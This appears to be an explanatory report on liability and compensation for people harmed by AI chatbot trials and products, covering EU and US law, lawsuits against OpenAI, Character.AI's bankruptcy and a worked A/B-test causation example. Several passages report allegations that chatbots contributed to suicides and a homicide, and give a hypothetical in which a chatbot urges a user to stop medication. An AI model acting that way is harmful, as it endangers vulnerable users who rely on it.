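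People whose losses fall outside the directive generally have to prove that someone was at fault. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make this easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The proposal stalled, as the law firm Taylor Wessing describes, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The proposed rules might have helped the rejected job applicant, who now depends on her country's rules of evidence and, if she belongs to a protected group, on discrimination law.

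In most American states, strict product liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute a product. Lending a tool to a clinic may count as distributing it, but a company that drives its own test car arguably hasn't distributed it, so an injured pedestrian would probably have to prove negligence.

Some states also have sandboxes that relax the rules for companies testing AI. Under a 2024 law, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign an agreement with a company that sets out when the company must repay users, how long it has to correct violations and what reduced fines it faces. Applicants must show that they have enough money to meet their obligations during the test. A Texas law in force since January 2026 lets approved companies test for up to three years. During that time, the attorney general cannot pursue them for breaking rules that the programme has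 waived.

These laws mainly limit what the state can do to a company. Neither creates a fund for people harmed by a test. Utah's restitution rule could help if officials insist on it in each agreement. Its check on an applicant's finances is also useful, but a company with enough money at the start of a test may have spent it by the end.

### Lawsuits over released chatbots

American courts are now considering what companies owe people harmed by chatbots. Nearly all of these cases concern released products, so they are only an indirect guide to how courts would treat a field trial.

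The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI's defence is partly about causation. It replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and it pointed to messages in which he described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

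Bystanders' families have sued too. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Fortune (2025) described the case as the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide. The estate alleges that Microsoft approved the release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short.

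In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The ruling lets the suit proceed but does not establish that ChatGPT caused the deaths. Many of the private suits in California's state courts are now coordinated in a single proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

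On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, so its suit comes closest of these to a dispute about a field trial.

The complaints about rushed releases also matter for trials. Liability for released products makes a careful trial worth its cost, because the trial can prevent larger claims later.

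### When the developer cannot pay

Winning a lawsuit does little for an injured person if the company has no money to pay. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, was once worth more than $1 billion. Several families sued it, alleging that its chatbots had harmed their children or contributed to their suicides. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let one mother pursue product liability claims over the app's design. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* that the company settled the families' cases in 2026 for an undisclosed amount.

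Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with debts of more than $50 million (Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Lawsuits were therefore one of several causes, and the company might have failed without them because it spent more than it earned.

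At the auction in early December, the winning bidder offered more than $32 million for the platform, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence and some other assets (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Only $24.7 million of the platform bid was cash, according to The News International (2026). The two sales would therefore raise about $44.7 million in cash, less than the company owes, even before the costs of the bankruptcy. A court is due to decide at a hearing on 7 and 8 December whether the sales go ahead (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026).

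The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In such a sale, the buyer can run the same chatbot without taking on the old company's debts, and the people the old company owes must generally seek payment from the sale money. Injured users are usually paid after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy, and they share what is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. If $20 million were left for ordinary creditors with claims of $50 million, each would get 40 cents on the dollar. If injured users then proved another $50 million in claims, everyone would get 20 cents. Liability insurance could add to that money if the company has a policy that covers these injuries.

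A bankruptcy can also affect the evidence. Harrison Dupré reports that Character.AI is selling account information and chat logs from about 21 million users, and that 42 state attorneys general oppose the sale. Deleting the logs instead could destroy a user's only proof of what the chatbot told them. A court could order an independent custodian to keep a sealed copy for people with claims.

The EU's product liability directive lets member states set up schemes to compensate victims of insolvent manufacturers but does not require them to. European countries already have bodies that compensate people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar body for AI trials could also help people who know a test harmed them but cannot find out who ran it.

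### Two hundred extra crises

A solvent developer may still owe nothing if nobody can prove whom its system harmed. In a hypothetical A/B test, a company gives version A of a chatbot to two million people and version B to another two million. Over the next few months, 1,000 users of version A (50 per 100,000) and 1,200 users of version B (60 per 100,000) have a mental health crisis.

Because the company assigned the versions at random, the two groups should have been almost equally vulnerable to begin with. A difference of 200 would be very unlikely to arise by chance in groups this large, so version B almost certainly caused harm. The chance that it caused a particular user's crisis is

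(1,200 − 1,000) ÷ 1,200 ≈ 17%

Allowing for chance variation, version B probably caused between about 9% and 23% of the 1,200 crises. In an ordinary civil case, the injured person must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. On these numbers alone, none of the 1,200 people can do so, and the company pays nothing for the roughly 200 crises it caused. All of them could meet the standard only if version B more than doubled the rate, to over 100 per 100,000.

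The calculation assumes that version B didn't prevent anyone's crisis. If it prevented 300 crises and caused 500, the total would still be 1,200, but the probability of causation would be 500 ÷ 1,200, or about 42%. The trial's totals cannot show which of these happened, so 17% is closer to a minimum than a precise estimate.

More detailed data can also change who wins. Suppose the extra crises were all among people who used the chatbot late at night. That group had 100 crises with version A and 300 with version B, while everyone else had 900 with each. Version B then caused about 67% of the 300 crises among its night users, so all 300 claims could meet the standard. If each won in full, the company would pay for 300 crises, although it had caused about 200.

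#### Paying in proportion

Under proportional liability, the company pays each person a share of their loss equal to the probability that it caused the loss. If each crisis cost $30,000, the outcomes would be as follows.

| Rule | Each of the 1,200 people receives | The company pays |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Nothing | Nothing |
| Proportional payment | $5,000 | $6 million |
| Full payment to everyone | $30,000 | $36 million |

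Proportional payment makes the company pay $6 million, the full cost of the 200 crises it caused at $30,000 each. It is less accurate for individuals. The 200 people whom version B harmed get a sixth of their losses, and $5 million goes to the 1,000 people who would have had a crisis anyway. Nobody can tell the two groups apart, so the only alternative is to pay none of them.

Britain's compensation scheme for nuclear workers with cancer, for example, pays in a similar way, making partial payments when the probability that radiation caused the disease is at least 20%. Version B's users would fall just short of that threshold, so a scheme for AI trials would need a lower one, or none, to cover them.

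Proportional payment also works poorly if few people claim. If only 120 of the 1,200 did, the company would pay $600,000 instead of $6 million. A fund could avoid this by charging the company the full $6 million as soon as the trial results showed the excess. It could then spend $2.4 million on counselling, at $2,000 for each of the 1,200 people, and pay $30,000 to each of the 120 with the most severe losses. The fund would still not know whose crises the chatbot had caused, but it would spend the money where it helped most.

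#### What assignment logs can prove

An assignment log records which version of the chatbot each user had and when. It can show that someone had version B during the week of their crisis, or that they had version A and so cannot blame version B. With outcome data as well, a court can compare the two groups. Plaintiffs suing over released chatbots cannot easily make such a comparison because everyone received the same product. The comparison cannot show that a particular person would have stayed well with version A. That requires individual evidence, such as a conversation in which the chatbot urged them to stop taking their medication.

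Under the new EU rules, a person with a plausible claim can ask a court to make the company disclose such records, and the company may have to compile them for the purpose. If it doesn't disclose them, the court must presume that the product was defective. If a product is defective and the injury is of a kind the defect typically causes, the court must also presume that the defect caused it. All 1,200 people might then start with a presumption in their favour. But the company can try to rebut it, and would point out that by its own figures about five in six of them would have had a crisis anyway. National courts will have to decide whether that is enough to rebut the presumption.

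Accurate records can therefore help either side. The bigger danger is that a company decides not to measure crises, so that nobody can calculate an excess. Regulators could prevent this by requiring companies to keep assignment logs and track serious harm in any large test that might affect users' mental health.

### Comparing the remedies

Four remedies could make it easier for injured people to get paid.

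| Remedy | Who pays | Speed | Effect on careful testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The developer, or its insurer if it has one | Quick if the developer settles, otherwise often years | Strong when people can trace their injuries to the system, weak when they can't |
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer, out of developers' premiums | Faster if the injured person can claim directly from the insurer | Good if riskier trials cost more to insure, weak if everyone pays the same |
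| No-fault fund | Developers, through a levy | Fast for fixed payments, slower for large or disputed ones | Weak with a flat levy, stronger if the levy depends on measured harm |
| Bond posted before the trial | The developer, from money already set aside | Fast if an independent administrator holds the money | Strong up to the value of the bond, but with an incentive to hide harm |

Strict liability gives an injured person the right to be paid, and compulsory insurance makes sure the money exists. This combination suits road tests because the injuries are usually obvious and insurers have long experience of car crashes. It would do less for the users of version B, who must still prove causation. Insurers may also refuse to cover a new kind of chatbot, or charge so much that only the largest companies can test one. That is useful when the trial is dangerous, but an insurer may also refuse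 simply because it has no data.

A compensation fund suits cases where harm shows up only in statistics, or where nobody can identify the people harmed until long after the trial. Careful developers may end up paying for careless ones, but charging each developer for the excess harm measured in its own trials would largely avoid this. Such charges would give companies a reason not to look for harm, so the fund would need an independent party to measure it.

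A bond protects people best if the developer becomes insolvent, provided the law keeps the money from the developer's other creditors. Its size could depend on how many people the trial exposes. Suppose a regulator thinks that, at worst, a new chatbot might cause 20 extra crises per 100,000 users, each costing $30,000. A trial on two million people would need a bond of $12 million, while a trial on 20,000 would need $120,000. A start-up could afford the smaller trial, and a large company would also have a financial reason to start with a small trial.

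But harm is harder to prove statistically in a small trial. With 20,000 people in each group, the crisis rates in the A/B example would produce 10 crises with version A and 12 with version B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An administrator who waited for a clear excess would return the bond in full, even if the chatbot had pushed two people into a crisis. In a small trial, an independent reviewer should therefore read the conversations that preceded each serious injury, with the consent of the person or the family, and be able to pay compensation based on what they find.
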